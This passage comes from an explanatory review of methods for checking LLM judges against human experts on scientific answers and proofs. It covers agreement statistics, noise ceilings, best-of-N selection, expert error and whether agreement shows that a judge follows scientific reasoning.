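| Answer relevance | 31.7% (0.00) | 22.7% (−0.02) | 43.3% (0.26) | 54.7% (0.23) |
| Answer recall | 25.0% (0.00) | 25.3% (0.09) | 58.3% (0.49) | 60.0% (0.21) |
| Citation precision | 53.3% (0.38) | 49.3% (0.22) | 50.0% (0.32) | 50.7% (0.27) |
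| Citation recall | 43.3% (0.31) | 49.3% (0.29) | 63.3% (0.59) | 53.3% (0.43) |

The judge's recall score agrees fairly well with the experts' ratings of coverage, though it looks useless when compared with their overall preferences. An expert may prefer a report for its citations even though another covers more of the subject. A developer who wants to test a coverage score therefore has to ask experts about coverage. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to compare systems.

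The citation results have a different problem, because the experts and the judge often checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers in AI and language processing checked the same 80 claims as the judge. They agreed with it 69 per cent of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75 per cent of the time on whether a particular citation supported the claim.

The judge was usually more lenient than the researcher. In 85 per cent of the disagreements about claims, the judge accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. This happened for about a quarter of all the claims. Adding more questions won't cancel this error, because it mostly goes in one direction.

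### Near-experts and deep experts

Hwang and colleagues found that tau-b was lower on all four criteria and the overall score when experts marked their own questions, even though one might expect people who know a topic best to make fewer mistakes and so agree most with a good judge. They conclude that an LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but can't match someone with deep knowledge of the topic.

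The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Percentage agreement fell clearly between near-experts and deep experts only for the overall score and citation recall, and it rose for relevance. The overall score agreed with near-experts on 66.7 per cent of 60 pairs and with deep experts on 58.7 per cent of 75 pairs. The standard error of that 8-point difference is also about 8 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each question contributes three pairs.

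The two settings also used different questions. Hwang and colleagues could not get access to Elicit for the deep-expert setting, so they used a system called Falcon instead. Since Elicit had caused much of the disagreement elsewhere, replacing it probably increased the judge's agreement with the experts and is unlikely to explain why agreement was lower in this setting.

In another follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and could see the judge's reasoning when it was available. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their original answer only 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Near-experts were more likely to adopt the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

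Many of the relevance disagreements were therefore not clear errors by the judge. But the result also raises a concern about using near-experts to check a judge, because a fluent explanation may more easily persuade people who know less about a topic.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that five experts and small expert-marked samples may not represent scientists in general. With only four or five people in a setting, one person's habits could noticeably change a result.

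### Systems of similar quality

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Hwang and colleagues repeated the first analysis with only two systems at a time. They compared the experts' top-ranked system, ScholarQA, first with the lowest-ranked, Perplexity, and then with the second-ranked, ScholarQA-CS2-SFT, a small model fine-tuned for the same task.

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
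|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA and Perplexity | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| ScholarQA and the small fine-tuned model | 55.3% | 43.4% |

Experts also agreed with each other less on the close comparison, but the judge's agreement with them fell much further. A study of only the first pair would have made the judge look better than a second expert.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, found the same pattern in automatic evaluations of general chatbots. They compared these evaluations against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The questions are general and the voters are members of the public, so the results don't directly measure agreement with scientists.

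They first calculated Kendall's tau between each automatic ranking and the Arena ranking over all pairs of models. Then they recalculated it using only pairs whose automatic scores were close.

| Automatic evaluation | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
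| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |

A difference of about two points matters because recent papers typically report improvements of that size on these evaluations. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, a tau of 0.196 means that, ties aside, about 60 per cent of the close pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

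Part of this drop is unavoidable. When two models are nearly equal, random variation in the judges' scores or the Arena votes can reverse their order. The low figures therefore don't prove that the judges are especially weak at comparing similar models, though they do mean that a tau of 0.87 over all pairs is no reason to trust a two-point lead.

Combining several comparisons may help. WildBench, another of the evaluations, compares each model with three reference models and averages the results. For pairs within two points, the average had a tau of 0.455, while the three separate comparisons had taus of 0, −0.333 and −0.429. But the 0.455 is based on only 11 pairs of models, eight of them ordered correctly, and using three references requires three times as many comparisons.

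The averages in *FindLink* show the same problem with scientific questions about cancers of the digestive system. The correlation is 0.958 across all 12 systems but 0.32 among the five that the judge scored between 2 and 3. Of those five, the judge scored GLM-4-9B 0.25 points higher than Hunyuan-7B, while the reviewers scored it 1.56 points lower. Five systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but this reversal is large on a five-point scale.

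### Choosing the best of several answers

Many applications generate several answers to one question and show the user the one a judge scores highest. This use requires within-question agreement, meaning that the judge and the experts rank answers to the same question similarly. Neither a system-level correlation nor a pooled answer-level correlation measures this.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 general prompts from Chatbot Arena, not scientific questions. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The study measures success by comparing the quality of the chosen answers with two extremes:

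recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Suppose the four answers have reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice scores 0.74 on average and the best choice scores 0.90. If a judge's choices average 0.78, it recovers about a quarter of the gap between random and best.

Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would consider acceptable. But recovery was only 21.0 per cent, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random choice.

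Differences in difficulty between prompts explain most of the gap, because they raise the pooled correlation without helping anyone to choose between answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation splits into two parts:

r = r_between √(BₓBᵧ) + r_within √(WₓWᵧ)

r_between is the correlation between the prompts' average scores, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each prompt's average. Bₓ and Wₓ are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores that lie between and within prompts, and Bᵧ and Wᵧ are the same shares for the reference scores.

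In this study, 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. With an r_within of 0.27, agreement within prompts contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.06, to the pooled correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers. A judge that could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt could still have a pooled correlation of 0.41, and one that matched the reference perfectly within prompts would reach only 0.63.

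Ties made the choice harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent, although 500 of these pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad answer. But with four answers per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, recovering 12.3 per cent instead of 26.2 per cent.

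Adding easy cases also inflates the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2 per cent, even though the judge was no better at telling the four original answers apart. In the cosmology study, the two systems without access to the papers had a similar effect.

The 21 per cent figure is not a good estimate of how well judges agree with people. Landesberg does not say who or what produced the reference scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used GPT-5 to produce the reference scores for what appears to be the same collection of prompts and answers. The judge in the later study was also GPT-5. In a pilot with 40 prompts, it recovered 79.8 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. The split into two parts is still valid because it holds for any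 two sets of scores.

Landesberg also tested the method on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, using correctness as the reference. Most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem, so problem difficulty inflated the pooled correlation less. The pooled correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within problems. Even so, the judge recovered only about 30 per cent of the possible gain.

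## How reliable are the experts' own marks?

Experts often give the same answer different marks, so no judge can agree perfectly with all of them. A correlation of 0.6 between a judge and an expert might be poor or close to the best any judge could achieve, depending on how well the experts agree with each other.

### The noise ceiling

Each mark combines a stable opinion with some chance variation. Write x for the judge's score on an answer and y for an expert's mark:

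x = s + u

y = t + v

Here s is the judge's average score over many runs, and t is the average mark that many comparable experts would give. u and v are the random deviations from those averages. The reliability of the expert's marks, R_y, is Var(t)/Var(y), the share of their variance that reflects real differences between answers. R_x is the same quantity for the judge.

If u and v are independent of each other and of s and t, they add nothing to the covariance of x and y. But they do increase both variances, which lowers the correlation:

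r_observed = Cov(s, t) / √[Var(x) × Var(y)] = r_true × √(R_x × R_y)

where r_true is the correlation between s and t. This is the attenuation formula. A judge with no random variation and a perfect r_true of 1 would still reach only √R_y, which is the noise ceiling.

The marks of two equally noisy experts have a correlation of R_y, so a developer can estimate reliability by having two experts mark the same answers. If their correlation is 0.5, the ceiling on the judge's correlation with either expert is √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging several experts' marks raises both the reliability and the ceiling, according to the same Spearman–Brown formula that applies to averages over questions.

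| Experts averaged | Reliability | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A judge can therefore agree with an expert better than a second expert does. In this example, two experts' marks correlate with each other at 0.5, and each expert's marks correlate with the experts' average opinion at 0.71. If a judge with no random variation correlates at 0.6 with one expert, its correlation with the average opinion (r_true) is 0.6/0.71, or 0.85. This judge is a better guide to the average opinion than another expert would be.

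The ceiling on the correlation is unknown when only one expert marks the answers, as in the cosmology study. An r of 0.6 could come from a perfect judge and an expert with a reliability of 0.36, or from a mediocre judge and a perfectly consistent expert. Asking the same expert to mark the answers again would reveal careless mistakes, but not whether other experts would apply the same standard.

The formula also fails if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. If both overrate fluent answers, their errors are correlated, and the observed r can exceed the supposed ceiling. Small samples can also put r above the ceiling. With an r of 0.6 and an estimated reliability of 0.3, the formula gives an impossible r_true of 1.1.

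### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements come from slips, such as a misread minus sign or a sentence overlooked at the end of a long day. A second reading usually catches these mistakes, and averaging several people's marks tends to cancel them out.

Other disagreements come from different standards. One expert rejects any answer that omits a key assumption, while another accepts it if the conclusion is right. Both may be consistent, so having them mark the answers again would not resolve the disagreement. A clearer rubric is a better remedy than averaging their marks, which produces a score that matches neither expert's standard.

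Sometimes a single expert could defend more than one mark for the same answer. A question that asks for "the measured value of the Hubble constant" has two well-supported answers, because measurements based on the early universe and on nearby galaxies differ. An answer that gives only one value is correct on one reading of the question and incomplete on another. Adding more experts won't resolve this ambiguity, so the developer has to rewrite the question or record both marks.

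The attenuation formula treats all three as random noise in v. This is reasonable for slips, but with the other two, a low ceiling may be a sign that the task needs a better definition.

### Separating the clear cases from the disputed ones

When experts disagree, a bad judge is hard to spot. If two experts split on whether an answer is correct, even a judge that guesses at random will agree with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's results separately for items on which people agreed and items on which they didn't.

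They demonstrate this on MNLI, a language test in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, and its label was the one it gave most often over 20 runs. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two markers.

| Items | Alpha, humans with each other | Alpha, judge with human majority | Judge matches majority |
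|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. But when all five people gave an item the same label, the judge gave a different one 11 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time on SNLI, a similar test.

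The gap between 1.00 and 0.83 exaggerates the judge's weakness, because Elangovan and colleagues chose those items because all the human raters agreed on them. A sixth person might also have disagreed with the other five on some of them. The judge's error rate on the clear cases is more informative, since slips and differing standards can explain few of those errors.

### Forcing one mark per answer

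*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines items for which more than one label is reasonable. In most studies, people must choose one label anyway. The alternative is a response set, in which each person selects every label they consider defensible.

Forcing experts to choose can favour the wrong judge. In a made-up example, 60 of 100 scientific answers have one clearly right mark and 40 are borderline. When experts have to choose, they accept all the borderline answers. Judge A does the same, while Judge B rejects them all.

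| | Clear answers marked correctly | Agreement with forced marks | Agreement if any defensible mark counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 48 of 60 | 88% | 88% |
| Judge B | 58 of 60 | 58% | 98% |

When experts have to choose a mark for borderline answers, A looks far better than B, although A made twelve real mistakes and B made two. The difference comes from the borderline answers, which the experts marked only out of habit.

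Guerdan and colleagues found such reversals with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, factuality and toxicity. When the models rated the toxicity of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced choices. With response sets, Mistral ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's than Mistral's were. This was among the largest differences in the study, and the size of the effect on scientific answers is unknown.

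They also prove that no analysis can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions settle every ambiguous case, for example by adding a "maybe" option. But response sets can be misleading too, because an expert who calls both marks defensible whenever an answer is difficult will make every judge look good. Developers should therefore report how often experts selected more than one mark.

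### The alternative annotator test

A developer ultimately has to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace an expert. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a yes-or-no procedure. It requires at least three people to mark the same 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert. For each answer, measure how closely the judge's mark matches the remaining experts' marks, and how closely the left-out expert's mark does.
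2. Calculate the share of answers on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out expert, ρ_judge, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge, ρ_expert. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_expert − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for untrained crowd workers.
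4. Repeat this for every expert and correct the results for multiple tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Suppose three experts mark 100 answers. The judge's marks are closer than the first expert's to the other two experts' marks on 8 answers, further away on 16, and equally close on 76. Counting ties for both, ρ_judge is 0.84 and ρ_expert is 0.92. With ε = 0.2, ρ_judge has to exceed 0.72. The p-value is about 0.008, so the judge wins this comparison. If the comparisons with the other two experts give the same result, the judge passes the test, even though each expert was closer to the others twice as often as the judge was.

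Passing therefore supports only the claim that, for this task and this kind of answer, the judge is an acceptable substitute for one more marker like those in the test, given the savings. It does not show that the judge is as accurate as an expert. The result also depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models on ten sets of human labels, nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly every one failed with ε below 0.05.

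A judge can also pass even if it can't tell good answers from bad. In a set of news summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores, and it was the only model well ahead on that criterion. Yet across all the criteria, its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare scores more weight to deal with this.

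Weak human markers can also make the test easier to pass. A later version of *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends always reporting how well the human markers agree, and using an ε below 0.1 if agreement is low. It also describes a variant for studies with a single expert, which checks whether the judge or a group of non-experts comes closer to the expert's marks.

The original test requires the same people to mark all the answers, which is often impossible when experts have narrow specialities. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items with three human marks each and replaces one of the three with the judge's mark. By default, the judge passes if the substitution increases disagreement by no more than 10 per cent. If the human marks have an alpha of 0.60, for example, the mixed marks must reach about 0.56.

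Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35 per cent. Using the best of five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47 per cent, though selecting prompts this way makes the figure somewhat optimistic. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because otherwise the experts may agree too little for a judge to match them.

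### Astronomers who rarely gave the same score

Radio astronomers scored answers from *MAASAI*, the astronomy system, to questions about the research literature. They rated each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as scientific correctness and quality of synthesis. They wrote 105 reviews of 59 answers, 28 of which had at least two reviewers. GPT-5.5, the LLM judge, scored the same answers.

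| Range over the five criteria | Astronomers with each other | Judge with astronomers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 18–32% | 27–39% |
| Scores within one point | 65–76% | 73–89% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | −0.03 to 0.31 (alpha) | −0.04 to 0.14 (weighted kappa) |

Most scores were within one point of each other, but the average score was 3.69, and when most scores fall near 4, close agreement is easy to reach by chance. Suppose two markers ignore the answers and each gives a 3 a quarter of the time, a 4 half the time and a 5 a quarter of the time. Their scores will be within one point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

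The judge's scores also ranked the answers very differently from the astronomers' scores, with Spearman's rho between −0.14 and 0.20. But the astronomers agreed with each other on scientific correctness no more than chance would predict, so the noise ceiling for that criterion may be close to zero. Even a perfect judge might not match their scores any better.

All the answers came from one system and most were fairly good, which probably reduced agreement. Reliability depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how consistent the markers are. If an expert's marks have a standard deviation of 1 point around the true quality, and true quality also has a standard deviation of 1 point across the answers, reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the answers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the same expert's reliability falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2.

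### Models that agree with each other

Some developers avoid the cost of experts by checking a judge against another model. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), an astronomy study, shows the risk. Mao had five models and two human markers, a professional annotation team and a non-expert, label 90 research questions. They used abstracts of later papers to decide whether astronomers had since answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or ignored it. This task differs from marking answers.

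| Markers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human markers | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The two newest models, from different companies, gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions. Checking one against the other gives a kappa of 0.60, about three times as high as either model's agreement with the professional team.

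Mao concludes that the four labels are too loosely defined for anyone to apply reliably. The disagreement seems to come partly from different standards, since the non-expert was much less willing than the professionals to say that later papers had ignored a question. A second professional team might have agreed more closely with the first, so the kappa of 0.17 is a poor estimate of how well experts agree on this task.

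The models may agree because they share habits from similar training data, which would make their errors correlated, or because they applied the written definitions more consistently than the people did. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations; that would require reliable labels from another source.

Mao found evidence that the original judge, GPT-4.1, was using the abstracts. Given the correct papers, it classified 74 per cent of the questions as taken up by astronomers in some way. When Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question, the figure fell to 20 per cent. The test needs no human marks, but it detects only large failures.

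### Experts with precise criteria

Experts can agree well if the criteria are specific. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses LLM judges for three kinds of decision about formulas that models propose. Five researchers with scientific training made each kind of decision for 135 formulas, without seeing the judge's verdict.

| Decision | Judge with experts' majority (kappa) | Pairs of experts, average and range (kappa) |
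|---|---|---|
| Does a formula written from memory match the published one? | 0.77 | 0.76 (0.62–0.88) |
| Does a formula meet each scientific requirement? | 0.82 | 0.87 (0.82–0.91) |
| How much of a hidden formula did the model recover? | 0.84 | 0.84 (0.74–0.90) |

The judges' kappas all fall within the range for pairs of experts, although the second is at the bottom of it. This comparison favours the judges, because the majority of five experts is less noisy than any one expert. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.5, a judge as good as one expert would correlate at 0.5 with another expert but at 0.65 with the average of five. Comparing the judge with each expert separately is fairer, and it gave kappas from 0.66 to 0.88 over the three decisions, still close to the range for pairs of experts.

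The criteria probably explain much of the difference from the astronomy studies. They include whether a formula's output stays positive and whether it depends on a particular variable, which the judge can check by running code. The sample also included similar numbers of good, middling and bad formulas, which tends to raise kappa. The results therefore support using these judges for these decisions, but they are weak evidence of how well the judges would assess a literature review.

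### When the expert is wrong

Several experts can agree on a mark and all be mistaken, and this matters more as the systems improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which specialists contributed with their solutions. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. The researchers first thought that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had got several of the problems wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

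Errors of this kind are common in older question sets. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, only 4 of 152 cases were real mistakes by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or automatic marking.

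Ansari and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written questions in condensed matter physics. The physicists repaired 29 questions or reference answers and removed one. The same judge scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 61.0 per cent before the repairs and 87.2 per cent after them. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent, but Ansari and colleagues also cut that set from 202 questions to 116, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

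A few expert errors have little effect on the results when many answers are wrong, but can dominate them when nearly all are right. Suppose an expert wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. The table shows the results when this expert and a perfect judge mark 1,000 answers from a weak system and 1,000 from a strong one.

| | Weak system (50% correct) | Strong system (98% correct) |
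|---|---|---|
| Answers the expert rejects | 525 | 69 |
| Rejected answers that are correct | 25 (5%) | 49 (71%) |
| Perfect judge's agreement with the expert | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| Perfect judge's kappa | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Agreement for a judge that accepts everything | 47.5% | 93.1% |

Neither the expert's accuracy nor the perfect judge's changes between the columns, but the judge's kappa falls by more than half. With the strong system, its agreement with the expert is only two points higher than that of a judge that never reads the answers. A judge that copied the expert's mistakes would beat both, with 100 per cent agreement. If a developer tunes a judge to maximize agreement on such answers, the judge may learn to reject correct work.

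Asking experts to review every disagreement, as Chandra and colleagues did, catches many of these errors. But reviewing only the disagreements cannot lower the measured agreement, because nobody checks for mistakes that the judge and the expert share. The developer should also have experts recheck a random sample of answers on which both agreed, without telling them which answers those are.

Some answers can be checked with less reliance on opinion. Chandra and colleagues rewrote their problems so that each answer consisted of hard-to-guess numbers, then compared the numbers without a judge. The expert's solution can still be wrong, but when the numbers differ, both sides have a specific calculation to check.

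## Does agreement with experts show that a judge can follow scientific reasoning?

Agreement alone does not show that a judge can follow scientific reasoning, because a judge and an expert can give an answer the same mark for different reasons. An answer with sound reasoning usually also reaches the right conclusion, uses the field's vocabulary, resembles the reference answer and reads well. A judge that responds to any of these features will agree with experts most of the time.

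### From agreement to reasoning

*QuArch* (2025), a set of questions about computer architecture, contains a typical argument from agreement. Eleven experts marked 925 written answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge, matched the experts' consensus 89.4 per cent of the time, close to the 90.9 per cent agreement between experts. The paper concludes that the judge is "eminently suitable" for benchmarking. (The 90.9 per cent seems to count only splits between "correct" and "incorrect" as disagreements, so the experts may have agreed less than it suggests.)

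The judge may well be good enough for benchmarking. But to conclude that it follows the reasoning in an answer, one also has to assume that no easier method would have produced the same marks.

Suppose a question asks for the radius of the event horizon of a non-rotating black hole of mass M. Light cannot escape from within this radius. The first column shows a system's answer.

| Step in the answer | Is it right? | Judge that compares results | Judge that checks steps |
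|---|---|---|---|
| Light of mass m has kinetic energy ½mc² | No. The formula only works far below the speed of light | Ignores it | 0 |
| To escape from distance r, it needs energy GMm/r | No. Newton's formula fails near a black hole | Ignores it | 0 |
| Setting these equal gives r = 2GM/c² | Yes. The algebra and the result are both right | Full marks | 1 |
| Total | | 3 out of 3 | 1 out of 3 |

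The two errors happen to cancel. Correcting only the first, by using mc² for the energy, would give half the right radius. The same kind of Newtonian reasoning also gives half the correct angle for how far the Sun bends passing starlight.

Expert marks can distinguish a judge that follows the reasoning from one that checks only the final result, but only on answers that reach the right result through faulty reasoning. Such answers may be rare. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers have sound reasoning and the right result, 5 reach the right result through faulty reasoning, and 35 have the wrong result. Experts who check every step accept 60. A judge that checks only the final result accepts 65, so it agrees with the experts on 95 answers and has a kappa of 0.89. If the experts also check only the result, the judge agrees with them on all 100.

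### When the judge cannot answer the question

A judge that follows an argument should recognize a good answer even to a question it got wrong itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that often require calculation, though they are not scientific. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench.

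Six models supplied 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14 per cent of cases without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the human verdict, measured by kappa, when they marked one answer at a time.

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
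|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | No | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

On questions that the judges had themselves answered incorrectly, their agreement with people was not far above chance unless they had a human-written reference. The judges also wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. This would happen if the same misunderstanding produced both the answer and the mark.

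The comparison within each row is the strongest evidence, because the answers stay the same and only the reference changes. The "yes" and "no" rows cover different questions, probably with different shares of correct answers, and kappa is sensitive to that share. This may be why GPT-4o with a human-written reference had a higher kappa on the questions it had got wrong.

These models are now old, and current ones can answer far more questions. But the difficulty is likely to return with research questions at the limit of what a judge can do.

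A correct reference makes up for the judge's lack of knowledge, and a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own references worked almost as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct (kappa = 0.61, compared with 0.69). Similar-looking references that contained an error reduced kappa to 0.21, below the 0.46 for no reference. In some cases, a judge identified the error and overruled the reference.

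But a reference answer also makes it easier for a judge to mark without following the argument. The judge can accept an answer because its final figure matches the reference, and Krumdick and colleagues' results do not show whether it did this or checked each step. Nor do they show whether the judge would catch two errors that cancel out, or recognize a valid derivation that differs from the reference's.

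The reference may also contain bad reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's 40 MT-Bench references and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A judge that compares only final answers would not detect the invalid reasoning.

### Marking proofs

Proofs leave less room for this shortcut, because the question often states the conclusion and graders mark the argument. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), experts scored proofs by 14 public models on 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given a reference solution and marking guidelines.

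The judge's average scores for the 14 models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. On the advanced problems, one version of Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7 per cent and the next best model 37.6 per cent, so that one model accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 of Google's internal systems.

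Luong and colleagues found that, on single proofs, the judge sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. A judge that relied heavily on resemblance to the reference would make both mistakes. They recommend using the judge alongside human markers when the mark on an individual proof matters.

Luong and colleagues also asked several models to sort 1,000 expert-marked proofs into four grades, without a reference or guidelines. The best, o3, chose the experts' grade 54.0 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. They say these results look so much worse than the correlations because there is no averaging over problems and the judge has no reference. Both conditions changed at once, so the results don't show how much each one matters.

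Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave newer judges the same proofs with a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with the human ones. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much to run, averaged 85.1 per cent agreement over four runs. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5 per cent of the time.

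If pass-or-fail marking depended mainly on mathematical ability, we would expect the stronger model to do better. Grayzel suggests that having a reference reduces the work the judge has to do, and notes that cheap judges were about 10 per cent less accurate than the best models in a similar study without references. Claude was still better at ranking the proofs by quality, with a Spearman's rho of 0.715 compared with 0.623 for GPT-OSS.

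Grayzel had three cheap judges mark all 1,000 proofs and counted a proof as passing only if all three passed it. Even this strict rule passed about 45 proofs that the human graders had failed, or one in seven of the roughly 310 that passed. The graders may have been wrong about some of the 45, but a mathematician who needs a correct proof would still have to check all 310.

Experts also find arguments harder to mark than conclusions. *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, compares the marks that several experts gave to the same solutions. They agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7 per cent of comparisons, but gave the same 0-to-3 score for overall progress in only 56.2 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the finer scale. The noise ceiling is therefore lower for a judge of reasoning, and a developer who checks the judge only on conclusions will not learn how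 well it marks reasoning.

### Scoring the steps of an investigation

Developers can test a judge of reasoning more directly by having experts score the same steps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, AI agents have five rounds of experiments to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms drives a simulated chemical reaction. In each round, an agent explains which mechanisms remain plausible, how they differ, what experiment would separate them, and what each mechanism predicts.

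In one example, a possible mechanism required the catalyst to bind an extra molecule of the starting chemical. The better explanation proposed running the reaction with very little of that chemical, which should stall this mechanism but not the others. The weaker explanation identified a real difference between two mechanisms but proposed adding the reaction's product, which would not directly test that difference.

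Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored each step from 0 to 2, and the researchers averaged their scores. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored two of the steps in 60 explanations. The table gives Spearman's rho, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Step | Experts with each other | Judges with expert 1 | Judges with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment to separate the mechanisms | 0.727 (0.510–0.901) | 0.407 (0.142–0.631) | 0.535 (0.304–0.710) |
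| Predicting what each mechanism would do | 0.651 (0.445–0.810) | 0.590 (0.360–0.763) | 0.723 (0.552–0.850) |

On predictions, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. If the gap on experiment design is real and not an effect of the small sample, one possible reason is that judging a design takes more reasoning. A judge can tell from the text alone whether a prediction is specific, but it has to work out how two mechanisms would each behave to tell whether an experiment would distinguish them.

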